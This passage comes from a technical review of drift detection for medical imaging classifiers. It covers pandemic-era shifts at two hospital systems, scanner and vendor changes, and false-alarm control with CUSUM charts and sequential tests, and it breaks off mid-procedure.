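Kore and colleagues examined the effect of averaging by simulating a change in the mix of patients from Trillium's hospital sites. Measures averaged across findings changed by less than 3%. Precision, sensitivity and the Brier score changed more than AUROC and F1 did, and scores for individual findings changed most. The team considered tracking every finding separately but judged that this would be noisy and would tire the people reading the charts.

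### Adding more patients of one kind

The pandemic changed many things at once, so it can't show which changes the tests are good at detecting. Kore and colleagues therefore built artificial shifts. The reference set was a stratified random sample of the usual patients. For a 10% enrichment with men, for example, they drew 90% of the incoming batch the same way and the other 10% from men only. They raised the enrichment in steps from 5% to 50% and repeated the sampling ten times at each step. The reference set and the incoming batch each held 4,000 images.

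A 5% enrichment with patients aged 18 to 35 was enough for the combined test to reach significance, but it took about 30% for patients aged 65 and over and for inpatients. The combined test was usually the most sensitive of the three, followed closely by the output-based test.

Part of the difference between the age groups comes from their different starting shares. Young adults made up 6% of Trillium's patients, so a 5% enrichment raised their share to 10.7%. A 30% enrichment of the over-65s raised their share from 62% to 73.4%. The enrichments differ by a factor of six, but the changes in share, 4.7 and 11.4 percentage points, differ by a factor of only 2.4. That remaining factor suggests, plausibly, that young people's radiographs differ more from everyone else's than older people's do.

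The same calculation does not explain the results for type of visit. Outpatients were 19% of patients and inpatients 57%, so an equal enrichment changes the share of outpatients almost twice as much, yet the tests detected extra inpatients more easily. Kore and colleagues had first expected increases in rare groups to be easier to detect, but they dropped the idea because of this result and say that the cause is unclear.

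They call this uneven sensitivity a hint of inequity, because a hospital whose patients were getting younger would get a warning much sooner than one whose patients were getting older, and the tests also responded differently to extra men and extra women. They could not examine race or ethnicity because Trillium doesn't collect those data.

### 500 images, 4,000 images and the pandemic

In the sample-size experiment, the team enriched the batch with men and varied the number of images. With 500 images in each set, the combined test's p-value never fell below 0.1. With 4,000, it fell below 0.05 only at an enrichment of 40%. If half of the usual patients were men, that would raise the share of men from 50% to 70%.

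The dilution rule reconciles this with the pandemic result, in which 500 images were enough. Going from 4,000 images to 500 raises the threshold for MMD² eightfold, so the shift has to be √8, or about 2.8, times as large. A 40% enrichment with men would have to become a 113% enrichment, so even a batch made up entirely of men would fall slightly short. The pandemic must therefore have changed the radiographs, as the autoencoder and the classifier represent them, more than replacing every patient with a man would have. That isn't surprising, because the pandemic brought a new disease and sicker patients, and it affected much of the stream.

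The figure of 4,000 images also depends as much on the representation as on chest radiographs. With self-supervised features, Roschewitz and colleagues needed only 250 images to detect most sex shifts in chest radiographs, including shifts about as large as the 40% enrichment. A hospital that treats Kore and colleagues' result as a minimum batch size for MMD would wait much longer than necessary.

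The p-values are also averages over repeated samples, so they don't give the detection rate. When the average is 0.1, some samples can still have p-values below 0.05. The experiment therefore shows that the test is unreliable at detecting a change in sex with 500 images, but not that it has no power.

### How far the Trillium result goes

The pandemic is one event in one hospital system, so it shows that the combined test can detect a very large shift, but not how often it would do so. Kore and colleagues also did not correct for testing many windows in a row. At a 5% level, 12 independent monthly tests would raise at least one false alarm 46% of the time with no shift at all. The alarms at the start and end of the first wave fit the known dates too well to be plausible accidents, but an alarm at a less eventful time would be much harder to interpret.

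The selection of images probably made the shift smaller than it would have been in live monitoring. Restricting the data to the ten most used machines removed few images, since those machines produced about 98% of Trillium's total. But if a hospital brought extra portable machines into service during the wave, their images would be among those removed. The selection also excluded images with incomplete records, which may well be more common when staff are under pressure.

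Kore and colleagues also left out the KS test and PCA, so their study doesn't show whether the output-based KS tests that did best on digits and photographs would have detected the wave sooner.

### The same wave in Boston

In *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024) studied the pandemic using 90,581 chest X-ray examinations of 60,062 adults at Massachusetts General Hospital from July 2019 to June 2021. They trained a classifier for nine findings on the first three months, used October to December 2019 as a fixed reference set, and treated the next 18 months as the incoming stream. A large language model extracted the labels from the radiologists' reports.

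Their data show what changed.

| | October to December 2019 | January 2020 to June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Portable machine | 27.8% | 51.4% |
| Inpatients | 14.4% | 27.8% |
| Tubes, lines and other support devices | 24.4% | 32.9% |
| Fluid in the lung tissue (edema) | 10.6% | 15.4% |
| Pneumonia | 13.8% | 16.9% |
| Enlarged heart | 13.7% | 13.3% |
| Women | 49.4% | 46.0% |
| Average age | 59.5 years | 58.6 years |

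Age and sex hardly changed, so a hospital that tracked only demographics would have noticed little. The large changes were in how sick the patients were and how staff took the images. The second column includes more than two months before the emergency, which makes the contrast look smaller than it was.

Merkow and colleagues used a score, MMC+, rather than a two-sample test. It measures how far each 30-day window lies from the reference set in the images, as a pretrained network represents them, the classifier's nine scores, and 17 items of recorded data such as the scanner model and the patient's age. A score of zero is typical of a window within the reference period, and they set the alarm at 10. All three parts of the score rose together in mid-March 2020 and stayed high. With a fixed reference set, the signal lasts as long as the difference does, unlike the signal at Trillium. They later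 showed that a new reference set, from October to December 2020, brought the score back to its normal range.

The wave looked different in different parts of the hospital. The score for the emergency room jumped and stayed up. At an operating room in the outpatient center, the number of images dropped, then no images arrived for 50 days, and afterwards the stream resumed without a lasting shift. A test on the pooled images would have mixed these two patterns.

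### An AUROC that did move

In the Boston data, the AUROC for detecting an enlarged heart fell noticeably, which Merkow and colleagues link to the direction of the X-ray beam. When the beam enters from the front (the anteroposterior, or AP, view), the heart is farther from the detector and looks bigger than when the beam enters from the back. AP views rose from less than 20% of images to more than 40% by mid-2020. Huang and colleagues note that patients with severe COVID-19 are typically lying down and get an AP image, while healthier patients stand and the beam enters from the back.

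The study can't rule out another explanation, that the labels got worse during the pandemic. In MIMIC-CXR, labels taken from inpatients' reports missed most enlarged hearts. The share of inpatients at Boston nearly doubled, and edema and support devices became more common, yet the share of reports with an enlarged heart stayed at 13% to 14%. Sicker patients would normally have more enlarged hearts, so radiologists may have mentioned them less often. If so, the measured AUROC could have fallen even if the classifier read the images as well as before. Merkow and colleagues checked that their language model reads reports accurately for most findings, but that check can't detect findings the reports leave out.

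The view position received almost no weight in the MMC+ score, 0.0008 of a total of 1, compared with 0.0458 for the number of bits stored per pixel. The team weighted the 17 recorded items by how closely changes in each one tracked the AUROC during the reference period. The share of AP views may not have varied enough in the autumn of 2019 to show its effect. Weights learned in calm months can easily be too low for the item that matters in a crisis, although here the images and the classifier's scores still revealed the shift.

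### A rerun of the MMD test

Merkow and colleagues also ran the kind of MMD test that Kore and colleagues had used on the Boston stream. The p-value fluctuated and often fell below 0.05 when, in their judgment, no substantial shift had occurred. They call these false alarms and argue that a hospital should track the size of the difference instead of a p-value.

Some of the alarms may have been statistically correct. The stream averaged about 4,300 images a month, enough for a test to detect small, real differences between months, such as a change in season. Whether such an alarm is a nuisance depends on what the hospital wants to know. The team's own score also helped decide which periods counted as quiet, which favors that score in the comparison. Four of the team work for Microsoft, which develops monitoring software, and several are inventors on a pending patent application related to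 the method.

Even so, the volatility is a reason for caution about the Trillium result, because two well-timed alarms are less impressive if the same kind of test also raises alarms in ordinary months.

### Few other studies of the pandemic in imaging

Published tests of pandemic-era shift in medical images are scarce. According to the 2024 survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, which includes the study at Trillium among its examples, methods for detecting drift in medical imaging are "still limited". Merkow and colleagues attribute the scarcity to the fact that labeled data from natural shifts are rare and hospitals seldom share them.

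Other hospitals checked their models with labels. *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance of a Chest X-ray Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Support Tool* followed software that looked for COVID-19 itself at 12 hospitals in the United States. In the first week, in November 2020, 139 of 683 images (20.4%) came from patients with a positive laboratory test. From January to mid-March 2021 the share was 4.8% of 5,335 images, though the later count covered only images that had triggered the software's alert. The laboratory tests supplied the labels, so the team didn't need a two-sample test. Without them, an output-based test might have detected the fall. If the software flagged 86% of diseased and 20% of healthy images, like the model in the earlier example, a 15.6-point drop in prevalence would create a gap of about 0.10 between the two score distributions, just above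 the 0.086 that a single KS test needs with 500 images in each set.

*Domain Shifts in Machine Learning Based Covid-19 Diagnosis From Blood Tests* notes that most earlier COVID-19 models had been evaluated on random samples, which hides any change over time. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* reports that one institution had fewer planned operations and sicker surgical patients during the first wave, but that the figures had almost returned to their earlier levels after the second. During such a recovery, the signal from a monitor with a fixed reference set would fall, while a monitor with a moving reference set could raise a second alarm.

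## Changes of scanner, vendor and imaging equipment

When a hospital replaces an X-ray detector or installs new processing software, the images change but the kinds of patients stay the same, whereas during the pandemic both patients and machines changed. Two-sample tests detect changes in equipment well in experiments, but most of these experiments compare machines that were in use side by side. There is very little evidence from replacements made on a known date.

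### How a machine alters the picture

A digital X-ray detector turns the rays that pass through the body into an electrical signal. Some detectors first convert the rays into visible light, which spreads a little before a sensor picks it up and so blurs fine edges. Others convert the rays directly into electric charge. Pixel size and electronic noise also vary from model to model. Software then turns the raw signal into the image that radiologists read and classifiers process. It sets the brightness of each signal level, smooths out some of the noise and sharpens the edges, and each manufacturer does this differently.

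Sharpening software, for example, adds to each pixel a fraction of the difference between that pixel and the average of its neighbours. If the fraction is one half and the neighbours average 100, a pixel at the edge of a rib goes from a brightness of 120 to 130, and a speck of noise goes from 102 to 103. The ribs are the same, but every image has stronger edges and grainier noise.

A change of scanner shifts all the images in roughly the same direction, which moves the batch average too. A change in disease frequency affects far fewer images. If pneumonia rises from 5% to 10% of patients, one image in twenty switches from healthy to diseased, so MMD² is only 0.05², or 1/400, of its value between an all-diseased and an all-healthy set. A new machine that takes every image produces the full MMD² between its images and the old machine's. If a radiograph with pneumonia differed from a healthy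 one as much as one machine's images differ from another's, the test would need about 400 times as many images to detect the rise in pneumonia as to detect the new machine. The real ratio is probably larger, since pneumonia alters only part of the lungs and a new machine alters the whole image.

The effect on the task classifier's scores is less predictable. A classifier trained on images from many machines may give nearly the same scores on all of them, while a classifier applied to images from an unfamiliar machine may score them systematically higher or lower. In an output-based test, such a shift can be indistinguishable from a change in disease prevalence.

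A hospital normally knows when it has bought a new machine, so the test is most useful for unannounced changes. *CheXstray* (2022), which proposes a method for monitoring chest X-ray streams, notes that a hardware change may be missing from the data recorded with each image and invisible to the eye, yet still affect the classifier. The method uses a variational autoencoder to describe each image by the parameters of a probability distribution, then compares the parameters from a recent window of images with those from the reference set.

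An autoencoder's reconstruction error (the difference between an image and its rebuilt version) can also help detect a change of machine. An autoencoder trained only on the old machine's images will usually rebuild noisier or sharper images less well. Smoother images can be easier to rebuild, so an unusually low error deserves as much attention as a high one.

### Changing the mix of scanners

Roschewitz and colleagues created scanner shifts by resampling archives of images from several machines. Their chest radiographs came from PadChest, a Spanish collection of images from a Philips machine and an Imaging Dynamics (IDC) machine. The mammograms came from EMBED, an American collection of images from six scanners. The pooled retinal photographs ranged from high-quality camera images to phone snapshots. The 2025 version of the study gives the mixes used in the resampling.

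| Collection | Usual mix | Milder shift | Stronger shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest radiographs | 42% Philips | 25% Philips | 75% Philips |
| Mammograms | 79% from the main scanner | 55% from the main scanner | 33% from the main scanner |
| Retinal photographs | 87% from the largest source | 65% from the largest source | 60% from the largest source |

The milder shifts change the source of 17% to 24% of the images, about the same share as when a hospital with five X-ray rooms replaces one detector. Replacing a clinic's only machine would produce a much stronger signal. By the dilution rule, MMD² would be about 17 times as large for a complete switch away from the main mammography scanner as for the milder shift in the table. By the same rule, detecting the stronger shift in the chest radiographs, 33 points instead of 17, should take only about a quarter as many images as detecting the milder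 one.

The output-based tests, which had detected only a quarter of the mammography scanner shifts with 250 examinations, probably did better on chest radiographs. With 1,000 images, they detected an average of 60% across three kinds of shift: changes in the mix of machines, in the proportion of women and in prevalence. If they missed nearly all the changes in the proportion of women, as they did in the 2024 version, they must have detected at least three quarters of the changes in machine, even if they detected every prevalence shift. MMD on features from a self-supervised network detected every change in the mix of machines and in the proportion of women, but only 65% of prevalence shifts. The combined test detected close to 100% of all three.

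The weakness of the output-based tests also depends on the experiment's design. The reference set already contained the machines whose share increased, and the task classifier had probably trained on images from most of them. This is closer to a subgroup shift than to the arrival of a new machine. A classifier is more likely to give unusual scores on images from a manufacturer that was absent from its training data.

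### Telling a new scanner from a change in disease

An alarm from a feature-based test doesn't identify what changed, and the remedy depends on the cause. If a disease has become more common, a simple adjustment to the classifier's probabilities may be enough. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that the same adjustment can badly damage calibration if a new scanner caused the shift. Their procedure resamples the reference set to match the prevalence estimated from the classifier's scores, then compares the features and scores again. If the features still differ but the scores no longer do, the procedure classifies the shift as mixed, meaning that both the images and the prevalence changed.

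A new scanner can make the prevalence estimate wrong by shifting the model's scores. Take the earlier model that flags 86% of diseased images and 20% of healthy ones, in a hospital where 10% of patients have the disease. It flags 26.6% of images. If a new scanner raises the share of healthy images flagged from 20% to 27%, the model flags 32.9% of all images, close to the 33.2% it would flag on the old scanner if prevalence doubled to 20%. The procedure would then resample the reference set to a prevalence of nearly 20%. The features would still differ, but the scores might match. If they did, the procedure would indicate both a scanner change and a rise in disease, even though prevalence had not changed. The last comparison uses the whole distribution of scores, not just the flagged share, which makes such a coincidence less likely but doesn't rule it out.

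In the 2024 version, the procedure correctly identified 85% of prevalence shifts and 89% of scanner shifts from 500 incoming images, or 250 examinations for mammograms. In the 2025 version, which left out one of the two chest radiograph collections, the figures were 91% for prevalence shifts and 87% for scanner and sex shifts combined. Mixed shifts were harder to identify, with 75% correct. Doubling the batch to 1,000 images helped, but unevenly. The procedure then recognized a simultaneous change of scanner and prevalence every time on the retinal photographs, 79% of the time on mammograms and 77% on chest radiographs.

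The two versions also define prevalence shift differently. The preprint wrongly assumes that P(Y | X), the chance that an image with a given appearance shows disease, stays the same, but this chance rises when the disease becomes more common. The 2025 version corrects the definition so that P(X | Y), the appearance of diseased and of healthy images, stays the same instead.

### A change of manufacturer in Glasgow

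A nasogastric tube carries food and medicine through the nose into the stomach, and a tube that ends up in a lung can kill the patient. Doctors therefore check its position on a chest radiograph. Drozdov, Dixon and colleagues (2023), in *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support*, trained a classifier for this task on radiographs from 14 hospital sites in Glasgow and 11 radiography systems. It classified tubes as satisfactory, malpositioned, or inside the airways.

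The correct class, which is the position of the tube, accounted for 58% of the variation in the classifier's inner layer. The machine's manufacturer, the patient's age and the hospital department together accounted for another 20%, although none has much to do with where the tube lies. So even a network trained only to classify tube position retained some information about the equipment.

The drift detection method reduced the inner layer's output to a few numbers per image. A random forest, a large set of decision trees, then gave each image a probability of having drifted. These probabilities were "out-of-bag", meaning that each came only from trees that had not trained on that image. A KS test compared the probabilities in a test set with those expected without drift. The p-value was 0.41 when the test images met the same inclusion criteria as the training images, and below 0.001 when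 they came from a different manufacturer's equipment.

The classifier and the drift test stayed the same in both comparisons, but the patients differed because nobody X-rayed the same people on both makes of machine. The test also raised alarms for other differences between patients. For a model trained on patients aged 62 to 76, a switch to younger or older patients also gave a p-value below 0.001. A switch to images from the emergency department lowered the average p-value from 0.52 to 0.05. If one manufacturer's machines are mostly in certain departments, differences between patients could cause part of the alarm for the manufacturer.

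Drozdov and colleagues report that the AUROC fell in every case of drift. They introduced the changes abruptly, in a controlled experiment on old images, so the result provides little evidence about a gradual changeover. Bering Limited, which employed three of the team, partly funded the study.

### When different machines see different patients

*Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports pneumonia in 437 of 7,156 Philips radiographs (6.1%) and 216 of 10,837 radiographs from the IDC machine (2.0%) in its PadChest evaluation images. Raising the Philips share from 42% to 75% would raise the pneumonia rate from about 3.7% to 5.1%, unless the sampling held it fixed. A rise that small would hardly affect an output-based test with 500 images. But at a hospital where the machines' patients differed more, the same change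 in the mix of machines would change the mix of diseases more.

Stammel and colleagues partly controlled for patient mix by matching the groups on age and pneumonia before comparing classifiers. Classifiers trained on images from the IDC machine lost substantial average precision, a summary of precision across all levels of sensitivity, when tested on Philips images. Classifiers trained on Philips images did better on IDC images than on Philips images, so a change of machine can improve results as well as worsen them.

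They also trained a generative model to redraw an image as if another machine had taken it, keeping the patient's anatomy largely intact. On chest radiographs, the redrawn images predicted the direction of the real change in performance for every classifier and both machines. Simple alterations, such as increasing contrast or sharpening edges, consistently underestimated the performance loss on Philips images. On mammograms, the redrawn images predicted the direction correctly in 96% of cases but underestimated the size of the loss, especially for one older scanner.

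### Mammography from different manufacturers

The most detailed figures on how a new vendor affects a classifier come from breast screening. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, trained a cancer classifier on 12,285 cases from a British research collection. They used 3,221 screening cases from Hologic machines to set its threshold so that sensitivity equalled specificity. They then applied the classifier, with the same threshold, to images from three other makes of machine.

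The AUROC stayed high on all of them, so the classifier still ranked the images well, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity changed. The table uses Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so 0 means guessing and 1 means no errors. The last column shows the index after a correction that realigns the scores without using diagnoses.

| Scanner | Country | Cases | Index with the old threshold | Index after correction |
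|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto | Hungary | 4,152 | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Siemens | UK | 3,904 | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| GE | UK | 4,115 | 0.644 | 0.640 |

On the Giotto machines, the classifier reached less than half of its achievable index with the old threshold. Some of that loss may be due to the country rather than the scanner, since only the Giotto images came from Hungary. On the Siemens and GE machines, the index hardly changed even though the balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted. A sensitivity of 90% with a specificity of 70% gives the same index as 80% for both, but a screening programme would recall more healthy women at the lower specificity.

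The correction maps each score on the new machine to the score at the same rank in the reference set. If a woman's score is higher than 90% of the scores on the new machine, she receives the score that was higher than 90% of those in the reference set. About 250 new cases were enough to do this well. The method removes the gap between the two score distributions that a KS test measures, whatever caused it. If the disease had become twice as common, the correction would remove that difference too. For the model that flags 33.2% of images at a prevalence of 20%, it would reduce the flagged share to 26.6%, removing the flag from one flagged image in five. Roschewitz and colleagues (2023) therefore advise against automatic correction when the cause of a shift is unknown. Their later identification procedure addresses that situation.

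They also simulated two changes over time, with 250 cases a week. In one, a new scanner gradually replaced the old one, and in the other, the manufacturer updated the processing software. Both changes upset the balance between sensitivity and specificity, and the software update did so suddenly. They imitated the update by sharpening the old scanner's images. Stammel and colleagues found that simple sharpening matched real differences between machines poorly, so a real update could have a quite different effect.

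In *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening* (2023), Aguilar, Pacilè and colleagues compared scores from live use of the software. They all worked for its maker, Therapixel. They collected 36,581 reports from four American centres between April 2021 and December 2022. The software gives each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. For each centre, they compared the distribution of scores with a reference distribution for the same software version, type of image and manufacturer, using the correlation between the two histograms, where 1 means the same shape.

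| Centre | Reference from the right manufacturer | Reference from the wrong manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| US-1 | 0.998 | 0.374 |
| US-2 | 0.975 | 0.825 |
| US-3 | 0.995 | 0.707 |
| US-4 | 0.994 | 0.364 |

The scores depend on the manufacturer, so an output-based monitor needs a separate reference for each make of machine. The mismatch in the last column was deliberate, and no centre changed manufacturer to produce it. Aguilar and colleagues also ran a chi-squared test, which flagged the wrong manufacturer in only two of the four centres. That is surprisingly few, given an average of about 9,000 reports per centre. They may have run the test on percentages instead of counts, in which case the p-value would not depend on the number of reports.

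Their rule was to raise an alarm when the correlation fell below 0.95. At US-2, the lowest monthly correlation with the right reference was 0.923, so the rule would have raised at least one alarm at a centre where they judged the software to be behaving normally.

The most recent vendor comparison, *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026), tested a commercial system on 22,673 mammograms from three devices in a Swiss screening programme. It compared one threshold for all devices with a separate threshold for each, and concluded that performance varied considerably by device. The data included 130 cancers, or about 43 per device if evenly spread. A sensitivity of 80% measured on 43 cancers has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the study could reliably detect only large differences between devices.

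### Real changes of software and equipment

*The impact of updated imaging software* (Cai, Golatta and colleagues, 2025) reports the effect of a software upgrade for shear wave elastography, an ultrasound technique that measures how stiff a breast lump is from the speed at which a wave travels through it. Cancers tend to be stiffer. Doctors measured the same 385 patients with both the old and new software, and the average speed in the first measurement rose from 2.95 to 4.80 metres per second.

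The team had trained several models on 1,288 other patients, all measured with the old software. These models used the measured speeds and facts such as the patient's age, not the images.

| Model | AUROC, old software | AUROC, new software |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.902 | 0.941 |
| Boosted decision trees (XGBoost) | 0.872 | 0.934 |
| Piecewise linear curves (MARS) | 0.894 | 0.847 |

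The new software covers a wider range of speeds and separates benign from malignant lumps better, which probably explains the two improvements. The third model got worse on the same patients, though the evidence for that decline is weaker (p = 0.045). Cai and colleagues did not run a drift test, but the shift would have been easy to detect. The two averages differ by about 0.74 standard deviations, so a comparison of means with about 30 patients from each side of the upgrade would detect the change 80% of the time. An alarm would have been correct for all three models but would not have shown which one needed attention.

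*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a distribution shift found when Google's mammography system ran live on 9,266 cases at 12 sites of the British National Health Service, without influencing care. The shift required a new threshold. New equipment could have caused it, but so could different patients or a different way of selecting cases, so the trial doesn't show that a change of equipment was detected.

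None of these teams ran a two-sample test on a live stream while a hospital replaced a scanner. Monitoring is rare in routine use, and *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* refers to only a few recent reports of working systems. Retrospective studies can also exclude the relevant data. Kore and colleagues, for instance, kept only the ten most used machines at Trillium, which would probably exclude a recently installed one.

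A hospital can improve its chances of catching an unannounced software update by testing each machine against its own earlier images. Suppose one of five equally busy X-ray rooms receives an update. In the earlier dilution example, a test that needed 50 images to detect a complete change needed 1,250 from a pooled stream in which only one image in five had changed. The updated room produces 50 images in the time the whole hospital produces 250, so testing each room separately raises the alarm five times sooner, less a small loss from running five tests instead of one. This works only if the hospital records which machine took each image, and it doesn't help with a newly installed machine, which has no earlier images.

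## Repeated testing and false alarms in a continuous stream

A hospital that monitors a classifier repeats its test for years. With twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year without shift is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Testing more often or monitoring more classifiers raises this chance.

| Tests in a year | Chance of at least one false alarm | Average number of false alarms |
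|---|---|---|
| 12 (monthly) | 46% | 0.6 |
| 52 (weekly) | 93% | 2.6 |
| 60 (monthly, five classifiers) | 95% | 3 |
| 365 (daily) | nearly 100% | 18 |

In practice, tests are seldom independent. Consecutive daily tests on a 30-day window share 29 days of data, so the 18 alarm days tend to cluster. A fixed reference set also links the tests, because a set that is slightly unusual by chance makes an alarm more likely at every test. Dependence affects when false alarms occur but not their average number.

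If an abrupt shift happens once every two years and the hospital tests monthly at the 5% level, it can expect about 1.2 false alarms for every real shift. A hospital that pays for labels after each alarm would spend more than half of that money on false alarms.

### From batch size to days

Testing less often reduces false alarms but delays true alarms, and the delay depends on how quickly images arrive. The Boston stream of Merkow and colleagues averaged about 124 examinations a day and can represent a busy department. *CheXstray* used a stream of 11,509 images from 2014, about 32 a day, which can represent a small one.

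| Images needed | What a batch of this size detected in earlier studies | Busy department | Small department |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | Most changes in the share of women, with self-supervised features | 2 days | 8 days |
| 1,000 | Nearly every simulated shift, with the combined test | 8 days | 32 days |
| 4,000 | A 40% enrichment with men, with the Trillium test | 32 days | 127 days |

A shift usually begins partway through a batch. If the hospital tests separate batches of 1,000 images, the first batch made up entirely of changed images is therefore complete between one and two batch lengths after the shift, on average 12 days for the busy department and 48 for the small one. Testing the most recent 1,000 images every day shortens this to 8 and 32 days, but the small department then runs 365 tests a year instead of 11 or 12.

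The Boston data show this delay in a real event. Merkow and colleagues used 30-day windows, moved forward daily, and found that 27 windows after the state of emergency of 10 March 2020 stayed below their alarm threshold. That puts the first alarm on 6 April, when nearly the whole window fell after the declaration. They also tried windows of 15 and 45 days, and found that longer windows gave a smoother score but a longer delay. They advise sites with fewer scans to use longer windows.

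### A fixed or a moving reference set

Suppose a new type of image gains one percentage point of the stream every month. If a hospital compares each 30-day window with an earlier one, leaving a 30-day gap as the pandemic study at Trillium did, the difference is always two points. Against a fixed reference set, the difference is 12 points after a year. By the dilution rule, the moving comparison then needs 36 times as many images as the fixed one to detect the drift, and waiting longer doesn't help because its difference never grows.

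A fixed reference set has the opposite drawback. After a hospital has replaced its scanners and checked that the classifier still works, a test against the old images will keep raising alarms about a known change. Merkow and colleagues therefore replace the reference set once the data have settled and someone has audited the classifier, and they recalculate the score's weights at the same time. Without the audit, the hospital may adopt a period of poor performance as its new standard.

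The two designs can run side by side, with the fixed comparison to detect slow drift and the moving one to show when something changed. This doubles the number of tests.

### Weekends, winters and returning patients

Some differences between batches are real but harmless. On weekends, when most outpatient clinics close, a larger share of radiographs comes from inpatients and emergency patients. A busy department that tests every 500 images may fill a batch every four days, so some batches include weekend days and others don't, and a test may correctly find that they differ. Even a 30-day window can contain eight, nine or ten weekend days, whereas a 28-day window always contains eight.

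Pneumonia is more common in winter, so a reference set collected in autumn differs from a January batch every year. Comparing each January with the previous January removes the seasonal difference, but the hospital then needs at least a year of images and has to assume that nothing else changed during that year.

Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, borrow a distinction from industrial quality control between common-cause variation, which is the predictable variation of a stable process, and special-cause variation, which is an unexpected change. For known sources of variation such as season, they suggest modelling the expected value of each observation and monitoring the difference between the observed and expected values. If the classifier normally flags 30% of images in January and 25% in July, the hospital would track how far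 the share flagged each month is from the share expected for that month.

A batch contains less information when the same patients appear in it more than once, and inpatients may have a chest radiograph every day. Suppose a batch of 500 images has five from each of 100 patients, and images of the same patient have a correlation of 0.5. For estimating an average, the batch is equivalent to 500/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 170, independent images. The small department would need 48 days instead of 16 to collect the equivalent of 500 independent images.

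### Stricter thresholds

The simplest remedy is a Bonferroni correction across all the tests in a year. Twelve monthly tests at 0.05/12, about 0.0042, give at most a 5% chance of any false alarm in the year. For a KS test on one score, detecting the same gap takes about 1.7 times as many images as at 0.05. With 365 daily tests it takes 2.6 times as many, and the correction is stricter than necessary because the daily windows overlap so much. A permutation test needs more shuffles, at least 239 for the monthly schedule and 7,299 for the daily one.

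A continuous stream has no final test, so the hospital has to either limit the probability of a false alarm over a fixed period, such as 5% per year, or decide how often it will tolerate one. Independent monthly tests at the 5% level produce a false alarm every 20 months on average. Quality engineers call this average interval the in-control run length, and most methods for continuous streams start from it.

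### Control charts and cumulative sums

A control chart plots a statistic over time with limits that mark its normal range. The simplest type, the Shewhart chart, judges each point separately. It works well for isolated errors, but after a small lasting shift the points can stay within the limits for weeks.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small deviations. For a chart that watches for increases, the steps are:

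1. Express each day's value as the number of standard deviations above its normal mean.
2. Subtract an allowance, often 0.5, so that ordinary fluctuation pulls the sum down.
3. Add the result to the running sum, and reset the sum to zero if it falls below zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the sum passes a limit, often 5.

If a classifier's average pneumonia score lies 0.8, 1.4, 0.6, 1.7, 1.1, 1.5, 0.9 and 1.3 standard deviations above normal on eight consecutive days, none of the daily values is unusual by itself. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart that subtracts 0.5 from each value and adds up the results reaches 5.3 on the eighth day and raises an alarm because the sum exceeds its threshold of 5. For independent, normally distributed values, this chart gives a false alarm about once in 930 days and detects a lasting shift of one standard deviation after about 10 days. A Shewhart chart that raises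 an alarm when a single day's value is more than three standard deviations above normal gives a false alarm about once in 740 days, but takes 44 days on average to detect the same shift.

The method can be applied to the classifier that flags 26.6% of images when 10% of patients have the disease and 33.2% when 20% do. If the hospital charts the daily share of flagged images, the alarm comes about 5 days after the share rises from 26.6% to 33.2% in the busy department and about 14 days after the same rise in the small one. These delays assume that the hospital knows the normal share exactly and has removed any weekday pattern.

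An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart is similar but gives older days less weight. To monitor several measurements at once, Feng and colleagues recommend multivariate versions of the CUSUM and EWMA charts, as well as Hotelling's T², which measures how far a point lies from the mean while allowing for correlations. They warn that these charts can raise too many false alarms or miss changes when the data have many dimensions, so images need a short representation first.

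Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have also worked on control charts for medical AI. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes two earlier uses of CUSUM. One, by Prathapan and colleagues, monitors an AI system's performance over time, and the other combines features from trained networks with distance measures to find unusual inputs. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) addresses prevalence shift. It uses the classifier's predictions to estimate how much more likely each new image is under the changed prevalence than under the old one. An optimal sequential test accumulates this quantity.

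### Testing after every image

MMD can also run continuously. *Online drift detection for Camelyon17 medical imaging dataset*, a tutorial by the software company Seldon, applies it this way to the same multi-hospital tissue patches as the earlier simulations. An autoencoder, trained on 1,000 patches, reduces each image to 32 numbers, and another 1,000 patches form the reference set. The software keeps a window of the 20 latest patches. When a new patch arrives, it drops the oldest one, updates the MMD and compares the result with a threshold. It sets the thresholds beforehand from 50,000 simulated streams, so that an unchanged stream runs for 150 patches on average before a false alarm.

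One false alarm per 150 images would be far too many for a hospital, because the busy department would have one about every 29 hours. The 2021 study of a similar stream of tissue patches used a setting of one per 5,000 images, which is one every 40 days in the busy department and about every five months in the small one. To have only one a year, the busy department would need a setting of about one per 45,000 images, which would require higher thresholds and so delay detection.

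A window of 20 images also suits only large and sudden changes. If one image in five comes from a new scanner, the window contains about four such images, too few for MMD to detect the change unless they look very different from the rest. A longer window helps, but it delays detection of a change that affects every image.

### Tests that remain valid at any stopping time

An ordinary p-value is valid only if the hospital fixed the batch size in advance. If staff check the result daily and stop once it falls below 0.05, the false-alarm rate rises well above 5%. Some sequential tests allow this kind of checking.

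*Sequential Covariate Shift Detection Using Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2022) extends the C2ST to data that arrive in sequence. The statistic is still the accuracy of a domain classifier. The classifier can score each new image before training on it, so the test doesn't have to set aside part of the batch.

Adding bets to this procedure gives a guarantee that holds at any stopping time. Imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar.

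1. A coin toss decides whether the next image comes from the reference set or from the incoming stream.
2. The domain classifier predicts the source, and the gambler stakes part of the money on the prediction at even odds.
3. The gambler learns the true source, wins or loses the stake, and the classifier trains on the image.

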